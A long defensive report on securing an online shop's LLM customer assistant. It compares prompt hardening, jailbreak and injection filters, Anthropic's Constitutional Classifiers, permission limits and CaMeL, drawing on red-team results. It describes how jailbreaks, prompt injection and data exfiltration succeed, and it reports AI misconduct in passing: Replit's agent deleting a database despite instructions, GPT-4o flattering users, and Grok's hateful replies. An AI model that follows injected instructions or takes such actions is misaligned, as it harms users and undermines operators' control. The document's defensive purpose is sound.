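LLaMA leaked more often after hardening for three of the 13 forms, and GPT-4.1-mini did for one. The increases were one to three prompts out of 46 and could easily be chance, but an operator would want to know about them before replacing a prompt that worked.

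Sahu and colleagues counted fragments and paraphrases as leaks, so the rates do not measure how often a usable key got out. A weakness of the study is that the same model rewrote the prompts and judged the leaks, although people checked a sample of its judgements. The most useful lesson for the shop is that refusing a direct question is little evidence that a prompt is secure. All of the prompts had passed that test, yet before hardening, the most effective disguised request extracted most of them from every model.

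### When examples weaken a prompt

Developers often add worked examples to a prompt to show the model how to answer. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps against jailbreaks. The study compared a role prompt, which tells the model it is a safe and harmless assistant, with a task prompt, which says its task is to give safe answers. Each prompt was tested with either three ordinary questions and answers or three harmful requests and refusals added to it.

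The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on one of the four benchmarks, with 520 harmful requests and six known jailbreak methods.

| Model | No defence | Role prompt | Role + ordinary examples | Role + refusals | Task prompt | Task + ordinary examples | Task + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24.4% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% | 2.2% | 17.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13.5% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 2.3% | 7.3% | 17.0% | 7.2% |
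| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 15.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 5.9% | 7.4% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 21.0% | 5.4% | 4.8% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 24.7% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 48.0% | 9.2% | 14.2% | 22.4% | 22.6% | 27.5% | 38.5% |

Both prompts helped every model when used alone, but adding examples could undo the benefit. On Qwen-7B-Chat, adding three harmless questions like "What is the capital of France?" raised attack success under the task prompt from 3.5 to 24.7 per cent, which is worse than with no defence. The same thing happened on Llama-2.

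Wang and colleagues recommend combining the role prompt with examples, because on average this made the models about 2 percentage points safer. That average excludes Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, where both kinds of example made the model less safe. When that model and all four benchmarks are included, adding examples to the role prompt made the models slightly less safe on average, by 0.6 or 0.9 points depending on the kind of example. The evidence for using the role prompt alone is much stronger than the evidence for adding examples to it.

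They suggest that examples reinforce a role but distract the model from a task. That may be true of some models, but it does not explain why ordinary examples helped Qwen3-8B under the task prompt. They also tested only one wording of each prompt, on models with at most eight billion parameters, so there is no reason to expect the same numbers from a large commercial model. Even in larger models, though, an addition with no apparent connection to safety can probably weaken a defence, and the effect probably differs from model to model.

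### Grok in July 2025 and GPT-4o in April 2025

Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies on 8 July 2025, in large part because of how its instructions were worded. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July restored old instructions and stayed live for 16 hours. xAI experimented with the instructions and blamed three of them. They told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and keep things engaging.

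These lines concern Grok's tone and don't mention Jews or Hitler. xAI said they led Grok to match whatever was already in the thread, including hate speech, and to prioritize engaging answers over its core values.

xAI paused Grok's replies on the evening of 8 July. It then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt. Its apology followed on 12 July, and Observador's *Empresa de Musk pede desculpa por mensagens extremistas do assistente* (2025) reports that engineers had withdrawn the instructions.

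The effect of the new wording alone is hard to isolate. The pause stopped the posts, and xAI changed the code and the prompt together without publishing failure rates for either. The three lines may also not be the whole cause. *Elon Musk has created an AI monster*, an opinion article from MS NOW, describes antisemitic replies from the weekend before, when xAI had edited Grok's public prompt to treat viewpoints from the media as biased. Those replies came before the update that xAI blamed. MS NOW also cautions that Grok's answers vary too much to trace a particular reply to a particular instruction.

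OpenAI had faced a milder problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter its users. OpenAI changed the system prompt and then withdrew the update, so it is impossible to tell how well the new prompt would have worked alone, but OpenAI evidently did not think it was enough. The fault was in the model itself, so an instruction not to flatter could only counteract the tendency, whereas deleting a bad instruction from Grok's prompt removed a cause of the failure.

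### Whether prompt defences work at all

Schulhoff calls defences of this kind "the worst of the worst". He says that they "did not work at all" in his HackAPrompt contest in early 2023, and that recent research claiming otherwise is wrong.

His example is an instruction to ignore any malicious input and report it. The evidence mostly supports him on such vague instructions, since Microsoft's plain instruction barely affected GPT-3.5-Turbo. Later results on spotlighting also support his point about attackers who prepare for a particular defence.

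"Did not work at all" is wrong as a general statement, though. The role prompt cut successful jailbreaks on Qwen3-8B from 24.4 to 1.2 per cent of attempts, and the ticket website's hardened prompt stopped every direct attack. Schulhoff could fairly object that these attacks were fixed, but the attack on Google DeepMind's warning was revised against it, and its success rate still fell from 100 to 10.8 per cent.

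Much of the disagreement comes from different standards for whether a system prompt works. A prompt that only delays contestants in HackAPrompt can still prevent many failures with the shop's customers, most of whom are not trying to break anything.

### What the shop should leave to the prompt

System prompt changes are well suited to problems of tone and scope. If the assistant is curt with customers or gives opinions on politics, a few sentences will probably correct most of it, and an occasional lapse does little harm. The same is true of accidental misuse, such as the forwarded courier's message. The instruction to answer refund questions only from the shop's policy also belongs in the prompt. A role prompt is worth trying against the coaxed insults before the shop pays for a filter.

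A system prompt should never be used to store secrets or enforce permissions. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a publicly reported chatbot with the same fault as the shop's order lookup, which gave out other customers' email addresses and delivery details. Instructions can also fail without an attacker. In 2025, Replit's programming agent deleted a user's database despite an instruction to change nothing.

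The main advantages of changing the prompt are speed and price. The shop can do it the same afternoon it receives the red team's report, so hardening is a sensible emergency measure while a developer repairs the lookup. The new wording costs almost nothing, though the model has slightly more text to read with each email. Testing costs more, but the shop shouldn't skip it, because the Grok update and the three harmless questions both looked innocent. The shop should also keep the old prompt so that it can switch back within minutes.

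## What input and output filters achieve

A filter can work even when the model fails to follow its system prompt, because the filter runs separately. If a customer persuades a shop's assistant to write an insult, for example, an output filter can still block it. How much a filter helps depends on whether it can recognise the problem from the text alone, which is far easier for some findings than for others.

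### Fixed rules and trained classifiers

The simplest filters are fixed rules. A payment card number has a known length and ends in a digit calculated from the others, so a few lines of code can find one in the assistant's reply and mask it. Another rule can remove any link to a site that isn't on the shop's list. Before a reply appears on a web page, code can replace the characters that introduce browser commands, so the browser displays whatever the model wrote without running it. Programmers call this escaping and have long done it to text that users type.

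Rules are fast and give the same result every time, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) warns that they miss problems that depend on context. The card rule won't find a number that the model has spelled out in words. It can also raise false alarms. If the shop's order numbers are as long as card numbers, about one in ten will end in a valid check digit by chance.

Rule-based filters perform worst when the decision depends on meaning. A list of swear words would block some of the insults in the red team's report, but it would miss a politely worded insult to the customer's intelligence. It might also block a delivery update to somebody in Scunthorpe, because the town's name contains a swear word.

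To filter by meaning, the shop needs a classifier, a model that scores how likely a text is to be harmful. The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways to get one. The easiest is to ask an existing language model whether a text contains harmful content, but the shop then pays for another model's answer on every message. A developer can instead train a model for the task, which takes longer to set up but makes each check cheaper and faster. Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard are ready-made examples. The third option, a linear probe, is the cheapest to run. It applies a simple formula to the numbers that the guarded model computes while it writes. A probe usually needs retraining for every new version of the model, and the shop couldn't build one without access to the inside of its supplier's model.

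Rules suit findings where the harmful content has an exact form, such as a card number, a link to an unknown site or code that a browser would run. Abuse, forbidden subjects and injected instructions need a classifier, though classifiers work less well on injected instructions.

### Thresholds and false alarms

A classifier gives each text a score, for example from 0 to 1, and the application blocks text that scores at or above a threshold the operator chooses. Lowering the threshold makes the filter catch more attacks but also block more innocent messages, and raising it does the opposite. The operator can reduce both kinds of error at once only by using a classifier whose scores for attacks and ordinary messages overlap less.

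When attacks are rare, even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can block mostly innocent requests. Suppose an application receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks, and its filter detects 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of other requests. The filter blocks 95 attacks and misses five, but it also blocks about 5,000 innocent requests, so fewer than 2 per cent of the requests it blocks are attacks.

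In general, if a share *π* of requests are attacks, the filter detects a share *d* of them and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the proportion of blocks that are correct is

*πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Catching more attacks hardly helps here. Even if the filter caught all 100 attacks, under 2 per cent of its blocks would be correct. For half the blocks to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.5 per cent to just under 0.01 per cent.

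The formula also shows why a filter can look excellent in a demonstration. If half of the test messages are attacks, 99.5 per cent of the messages the same filter blocks are attacks, because only the mix of messages has changed. An operator comparing products should ask for the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, preferably the operator's own.

Whether 5,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged message. If the software refuses to answer, 5,000 customers get no help. If it passes the message to a member of staff who needs two minutes for each, the shop pays for about 170 hours of work per million emails, which it might accept. If the shop closed the account of everyone whose message was flagged, almost all the closed accounts would belong to people who had done nothing wrong. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers typically match the response to the severity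 of the threat, from blocking one answer up to reporting a user to the police. When attacks are this rare, a single flag can justify only the mildest of these responses.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented filters are meant to stop Anthropic's Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a much worse danger than insults. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) were most concerned with universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject. An untrained person trying to make a weapon would need help with many steps and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one.

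The "constitution" lists in ordinary language which kinds of content are permitted, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and which are forbidden, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without the usual safety training writes large numbers of requests and answers of both kinds. Software then translates and paraphrases them, and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trained two classifiers on the results and on a set of harmless messages. One reads the user's request, and the other scores the model's answer after every token, so it can cut the answer off partway through. To forbid something new, the developer edits the list and generates new training data.

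Anthropic first invited 405 testers to attack a prototype, told them how the system was built, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range from about 3,200 to 7,400. None of the 113 reports they submitted showed answers to all ten target questions, even counting answers with only half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

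The result was impressive, but the prototype was unusable because it refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. Its designers had set the thresholds to favour security and accepted the false alarms. A filter that refuses so much traffic will block many attacks along with legitimate requests.

Anthropic then built a more practical version. It tried thresholds in combination and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit allowed at most half a percentage point of extra false alarms on a collection of real multi-turn conversations. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same work, 86 per cent of 10,000 machine-made jailbreak prompts succeeded against Claude without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent with them. Computing costs rose by 23.7 per cent. Refusals on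 ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which amounted to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, too few to distinguish from chance. Sharma and colleagues add that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so a filter that hardly affects the average user may still inconvenience chemistry teachers.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of its filters designed to block questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants then did. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close.

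Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when in real use it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them and retrained them, as in rapid response. Both points are fair, but once one person has found a jailbreak, others can copy it until the developer notices.

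In the earlier test, a report that looked like a universal jailbreak turned out to depend on a programming error. The classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but the software around it let up to 128 further tokens reach the user. A smaller operator such as the shop should check that its own software withholds any reply the filter has flagged. This takes a few minutes and requires no clever attack.

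### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that further testing revealed a structural weakness in this design. One classifier read the request and another read the answer, so an attacker could get past both if the harm was apparent only when the request and answer were read together. They replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer in the context of the request. This made attacks harder but increased the compute needed for filtering by half.

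The final system reduces computation by putting a small filter in front of a more computationally demanding one. The first stage screens every exchange and passes on any that look suspicious, but only the second stage can lead to a refusal. A false alarm in the first stage therefore uses a little more computing time without the user noticing. The first stage passed on about 5.5 per cent of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal.

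The first stage of the final system is a linear probe. At each token it computes

*p* = *σ*(*w* · *a* + *b*)

where *a* is a long list of the numbers inside the guarded model at that moment, *w* is a list of weights learned in training, *b* is a constant, and *σ* converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers average the totals over 16 tokens in a row, so that one odd word cannot condemn a whole answer. They also concentrate the training on the places where the probe is most confident of harm. Without this, the probe would learn to be suspicious of a harmless opening just because some dangerous answers begin in the same way.

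A probe needs little compute because it reuses computation the guarded model has already done. The researchers estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Probes also make somewhat different mistakes from separate classifiers, so the second stage combines the two scores, giving 55 per cent of the weight to the probe. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, this kind of combination let fewer attacks through than either classifier alone. The test slightly overstates the benefit of combining them, because the researchers chose the weights using the same attempts, but they report that equal weights did almost as well.

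Human testers then attacked each design. The table shows how many serious flaws they found. A serious flaw is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Serious flaws | Attack attempts | Flaws per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Cost of filtering (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
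| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Red-teamers attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours, and none found a method that got it to answer all eight questions. Anthropic says the system adds roughly 1 per cent to the computation needed to run the model, down from 23.7 per cent for the system it described in 2025.

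The final system clearly costs less, but the evidence that it is more secure than the two before it is thin. Testers found one serious flaw in it, compared with two and five in the earlier two. They made 198,000 attempts on the final system, and at the two-stage design's rate they would have been expected to find between one and two flaws, so finding one is no surprise. There is better evidence that reading the request and the answer together helps, because the three newer designs had eight serious flaws in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the old design. This comparison is also imperfect, since the designs guarded different Claude models and the questions and rewards changed over the course of testing.

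Anthropic also describes the fall in refusals as an 87 per cent drop, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. But the version of the old design that Cunningham and colleagues built for comparison refused 0.073 per cent of traffic. Refusals fell by about a third from that level, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05 per cent comes from a month in which the system ran alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recorded what it would have refused. It includes any refusals that were deserved, so the false-alarm rate must be somewhat lower. In the example of a million requests and 100 attacks, if a filter made 500 blocks and caught 95 attacks, about one in five of its blocks would be correct. That share is ten times as high as for the filter with a 0.5 per cent false-alarm rate.

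People recruited through a reward programme are also not the strongest attackers. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

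Even so, the classifiers turned an attack that many people could carry out into one that took skilled attackers days or weeks, and they barely affected ordinary users. An operator whose supplier provides such filters gets that benefit without doing anything, but only for the subjects the supplier chose. For example, filters based on Anthropic's constitution for weapons won't stop Claude from being rude to the shop's customers.

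### Filters for injected instructions

Prompt injection is harder to filter. Every day, customers send the shop emails that begin with lines like "Please ignore my previous message, the parcel has arrived," which closely resemble the best-known form of attack. A classifier trained on injections can easily learn to treat certain words as suspicious wherever they occur, and then block customers who use them.

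PIGuard, a filter published in 2025, was an attempt to correct this tendency. Ning Zhang's laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis developed it with Chaowei Xiao of Johns Hopkins University and others. The university reports that PIGuard ranked first when Mozilla AI compared open-source filters for agents. Mozilla AI had no part in building PIGuard, so the result is stronger evidence than a developer's own test. But the university's announcement gives only the ranking, and the top filter may still miss many attacks or block many customers. The shop would need both error rates on its own email before it could choose a threshold.

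A filter can interfere with the user's task even when it correctly detects an attack. Zorz points out that a detection tool such as PromptGuard discards the entire suspicious email, which stops the attack but may also remove information the assistant needs. For example, a customer might forward a courier's message that contains a hidden instruction planted by someone else. If the filter discards the email, the shop's data stays safe, but the customer never hears about the parcel.

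This also lets an attacker cause trouble without getting the assistant to obey any instruction. Somebody who wanted the assistant to overlook a product review could add a sentence that sets off the filter. The shop could limit the damage by sending flagged emails to its staff, or by letting the assistant answer them with its tools switched off. Either way, a false alarm causes only a delay or a less useful reply, so the shop can set a lower threshold than it could if every flagged email were discarded.

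A filter's placement also matters, because many applications check only what the user types, while indirect injections arrive in other content the model reads, such as tool results. *AI Firewalls Are a Layer Not a Wall* (nate, 2026), a blog post from the API company Zuplo, describes Anthropic's approach, in which results from Claude's tools pass through an intermediate program that can run a small, fast classifier on them before the model reads them. The shop's software could similarly check the order notes and web pages that the assistant fetches.

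The post also cites some of Anthropic's own failure rates. A single injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time, but 5 to 6 per cent of attacks succeeded when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt them. At 0.1 per cent each, 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 9.5 per cent of the time, so repetition alone could explain the rise. These figures describe the defences in and around one of the strongest models of its time. Commercial filters should do worse, nate argues, because they usually run on much lighter models to keep up with traffic. He works for a company that sells other kinds of control, but his reasoning is sound and fits the results in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

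### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents, shows what can happen when such a filter misses an attack. The security company Aim Security disclosed the flaw in June 2025 and called it EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email, and when Copilot later read it while answering a question, Copilot could pass internal data to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything.

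Microsoft already had a classifier to catch injected instructions, but the researchers' email got past it. Other safeguards also failed to stop the data from leaving. Microsoft fixed the flaw in its own service, so customers had nothing to install.

The classifier may still have been useful, since a flaw like this doesn't show how many other attacks it stopped. But it was a mistake to build an application in which one missed email could expose a company's files. Limits on outgoing connections can keep the data from leaving even after an attack on the model succeeds.

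### Why a narrow subject is easier

Anthropic's filters and the injection filters use similar technology, so the difference in their results probably has more to do with what they are meant to detect. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them. Few innocent customers ask for anything similar, which keeps false alarms rare, and a developer can write down in advance what to block and what to allow, as Anthropic does in its constitution.

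An injected instruction may be an ordinary request, as Shi and colleagues pointed out. To judge it, a filter would need information about who wrote the text and what that person is entitled to see, and the wording often provides neither. Anthropic's experience with Claude Code's auto mode suggests how hard such judgements are. According to nate, the safeguard that reviews the agent's actions let through about 17 per cent of overeager actions, meaning those that went beyond what the user had asked for. That figure isn't directly comparable with the results on weapons, but it is very high for a company that does so well on weapons.

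Disguising an attack to get past a filter also hinders one kind of attacker more than the other. Somebody who wants weapons instructions needs a long, accurate answer, and the tricks that hide it from a filter tend to make the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74 per cent correctly under normal conditions, but only 49 and 32 per cent under two of the jailbreaks. An attacker who wants the shop's assistant to send one email is asking for a much easier task, so the loss of ability may not matter.

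Attacks also differ in how many times they must get past the filter. A thief who wants a customer's address needs to succeed only once, while a dangerous project may require many detailed answers. Sharma and colleagues model such a project as a series of steps, in which the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each. If the project has ten steps and needs a detailed answer to every one, the chance of completing it is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 per cent. The model is crude, since real steps aren't independent and an attacker can ask again, but it shows how an imperfect filter can still obstruct a long project.

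An operator can sometimes take advantage of this by giving its filter a narrower question. "Does this reply insult the customer?" is a much better question for the shop's filter than "Is this email an attack?", which depends on so much that the email doesn't contain. The filter can judge whether a reply is insulting from the reply alone, few honest replies come close to being insulting, and staff can rewrite any that the filter stops. For the email with hidden instructions, the shop might add a filter so that fewer attempts reach the model, but it should choose the assistant's permissions as though the filter weren't there.

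## What limits on data and actions achieve

A permission limit can work without detecting the attack. Even if the shop's assistant follows every instruction in a malicious email, its request has no effect until the shop's software acts on it. If the software first compares the recipient with the address on the order, no wording in the email can change the result of that check.

The comparison is reliable only if the information it uses is reliable. Suppose the order lookup relies on the model to identify the customer, then checks that this customer owns the order. A deceived model can name any customer, including the order's owner, so the check gives no protection. The software has to take the customer's identity from a login and the permitted address from the order record.

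### Kinds of limit

The simplest limit is to remove a tool. An assistant that only answers questions about deliveries does not need to issue refunds, and without a refund tool it cannot. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper whose authors openly accept this loss of capability, with designs that deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. A shop gives up little because it never wanted a general-purpose assistant, while a company selling one gives up much more.

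Developers can also narrow what a tool can do. A payment tool that accepts any payee and any amount would let a deceived assistant send a shop's money anywhere. A refund tool could instead accept only an order number and a reason, while ordinary code looks up what the customer paid, refunds it to the original card, and stops issuing refunds at a daily limit. An attacker could still get an undeserved refund on their own order, but the daily limit would cap the loss.

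Giving an agent a narrow tool protects data only if the agent has no broader tool that can reach the same data. Willison reports that Google's programming software Antigravity refused by default to open certain protected files, but its agent could read them by running a general command. The restriction should have applied to the files themselves rather than to only some of the tools that could read them.

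Another kind of limit is to run each database lookup with the user's own rights. Many applications instead connect through one account that can read everything, and rely on the model to retrieve only the right records. Brodt and colleagues point out that the harm an injected prompt can do depends on the application's privileges. If the shop used the rights of the customer who is asking, those privileges would be reduced to what the customer could see by logging in. The shop would have to ask customers to log in first, since anybody can forge the sender's address on an email. This protects customers from one another, but it does less when the user has wide rights. For example, an assistant that works for the shop's manager can still leak anything the manager may read.

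If an assistant runs code, the operator can isolate it in a sandbox, a separate environment with no access to other files or passwords. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes how OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, can run its tools in a separate container for each session. According to OpenClaw's documentation, this is "not a perfect security boundary", and users have to switch it on. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that each new capability needs configuring when tools are isolated, and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation.

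Blocking outgoing connections keeps stolen data from leaving. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode works this way, and Willison likes it because it relies on fixed rules rather than an AI system's judgement. OpenAI warns that hidden instructions can still reach ChatGPT in this mode and make its answers wrong.

A less drastic limit allows connections only to a list of trusted sites, which helps only if an attacker can't receive data at any of them. Researchers got files out of Anthropic's Claude Cowork, and credentials out of Antigravity, through sites on the default lists. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages without approval only to the user's own inbox, but opening such a message could load outside images and leak data in the requests for them. An operator therefore has to consider what happens to a message after it arrives as well as where it goes.

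The last kind of limit requires a person to approve an action before the software carries it out. Its value depends on whether people read what they approve.

### Removing one of Willison's three conditions

The shop's assistant meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft: access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders and a way to send data out. The table shows what the shop would lose by removing each one.

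| Condition removed | What the shop would change | Tasks lost | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Take away the order lookup | Giving delivery dates, changing orders, issuing refunds | Make the assistant give wrong general information |
| Text from outsiders | Replace email with a form made of menus, and show the model only text that staff wrote | Understanding complaints in customers' own words, reading forwarded messages | Little, unless customers' text survives somewhere, such as in order notes |
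| A way to send data out | Let the assistant draft replies and have staff send them | Immediate replies, especially at night | Put false or private information in a draft and hope that nobody notices |

Without private data, the assistant could only give customers information already on the shop's website, such as the returns policy. Removing outside text would leave the language model little to read. Removing the assistant's ability to send data out would keep most of its usefulness, and Willison considers this the easiest of the three conditions to remove in general.

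The shop can keep sending immediate replies without order data reaching a stranger if its software sends each reply only to the address on the order and strips outside images and links from it. Some honest people, such as the recipient of a gift, will then have to contact staff.

Willison's conditions cover only data theft. An assistant that could issue refunds but not send messages would satisfy him on that point but could still lose the shop money.

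### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts Willison's idea to cover harmful actions too. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes something or communicates with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as human approval or another reliable check on its actions. A refund counts under C because it changes something, so Meta's rule covers the case that Willison's conditions leave out.

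Meta gives an example of each permitted pair. A travel assistant reads the web and can access the user's private details (A and B), so it needs the user's confirmation before booking or paying a deposit. A research assistant can browse freely and fill in forms (A and C), but runs in a sandbox without the user's logged-in accounts. A programming agent changes internal systems (B and C), so its developers filter what it reads by who wrote it.

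The rule applies to a session, meaning everything the model reads before it starts again with an empty context. The shop could therefore split its assistant into two sessions. The first reads the email but has no tools, and fills in a short form with an order number and one of five request types. Ordinary code rejects anything else. The second session receives only the completed form, looks up the order and acts. A hidden instruction in the email could make the first session choose the wrong request type, but its wording would never reach the session that has the tools. The second session also wouldn't see details that don't fit the form, such as an explanation that a neighbour has the parcel.

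This works only if the form consists of fixed choices. If the first session wrote a summary in its own words, the summary could contain the attacker's instruction, and the second session might follow it.

Meta says that following the rule is not enough. A design can satisfy it and still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning, and the rule does not address an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges.

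### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) allows more varied tasks than a fixed form does. Willison calls it the first credible defence he has seen that doesn't simply add more AI (*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, 2025). CaMeL works in five steps.

1. A planning model reads the user's request, which CaMeL trusts, and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of the language Python.
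2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan line by line and calls the tools. It stores their results without showing them to the planning model.
3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second model that has no tools. This "quarantined" model returns a value in a set form, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their labels.
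5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a piece of code that inspects the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or refuses the call. If it cannot tell whether a recipient is trusted, it can ask the user.

Suppose a member of the shop's staff types, "Tell the sender of the newest email when their order will arrive." The plan fetches the email, has the quarantined model find the order number, looks up the order and sends the delivery date to the sender. A hidden instruction cannot add a step to this plan, but it can make the quarantined model return another customer's order number. The lookup then returns that customer's order, labelled as readable only by that customer. The policy compares the label with the recipient and blocks the message.

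In 2023, Willison proposed splitting the work between two models so that the planning model never sees the untrusted text. Google DeepMind researchers pointed out that an attacker could still change a value such as the recipient's address. CaMeL addresses this by writing the plan as a program, so an interpreter can label each value and check the labels.

CaMeL does not fit the shop's usual work very well because it plans from a trusted request. When the assistant answers email without staff, the customer's message is both the request and the untrusted text. The shop would have to write a standing request, or even the plan, for each kind of email it expects. That might well cover most of its email, but the result would be closer to an ordinary program that uses a language model to read messages.

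Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. This worries Willison, who after two decades of work on application security still finds permission settings hard to get right.

### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the benchmark that He and colleagues used for their retrained models, has 97 ordinary tasks in office work, Slack, banking and travel. Testers combine these with 35 attacker goals, such as sending money or leaking a file, to measure how often an injection succeeds.

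*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a full run of CaMeL's released code, adapted to the benchmark, alongside a run of the paper's own rival system.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 | 195 of 629 |
| SecureClaw | A small number | 59 of 97 | 356 of 629 |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 30 per cent of the ordinary tasks, against 61 per cent for SecureClaw. SecureClaw's developers ran the comparison and had to adapt CaMeL's released code, so CaMeL might have done better if its own developers had run it. An operator should still expect a substantial loss of completed tasks. CaMeL also needs more computation. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), with GPT-4o it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median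 task.

The loss of completed tasks comes largely from planning in advance. An ordinary agent can read a document and then fetch another that it refers to, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already allowed for that step. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, note that for some tasks the planning model cannot work out the steps without seeing the untrusted content, which the design forbids. "Do whatever the customer asks in this email" is such a task, and requests of this kind are also what make injection dangerous.

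### When several agents work together

Larger applications often have a managing agent that passes work to specialised ones. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not fully protect the group. The managing agent may copy an attacker's text from a database into its instructions to the agent that sends messages. That agent treats everything from its manager as a trusted request, so it bases its plan on the attacker's text. In the researchers' demonstration, the agents sent job applicants' details to an outside address even though each was running CaMeL.

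Their successor, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instructions. The researchers tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacked tasks for each model. The table shows the share of those tasks in which the attack succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
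|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Two older models account for nearly all of the 12.9 per cent. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help. Peters-Gill and colleagues sensibly do not treat this as proof that it is safe, because the benchmark's attacks do not adapt. The table therefore cannot show how much CaMeL would add to a strong model facing a determined attacker, and the argument that it would add something is based on CaMeL's design.

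The researchers also switched the policies off, so these results measure only the separation of the plan from the data. The difference between 0.2 per cent and zero is about nine attacks in the whole experiment. All of them had crossed from one agent to another in the way the researchers describe, which makes this small difference more convincing.

CaMeL reduced task completion less for better models. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. In one of the more worrying failures, an agent that could not find data for the requested dates returned data for nearby dates, and the plan continued as if the dates were correct.

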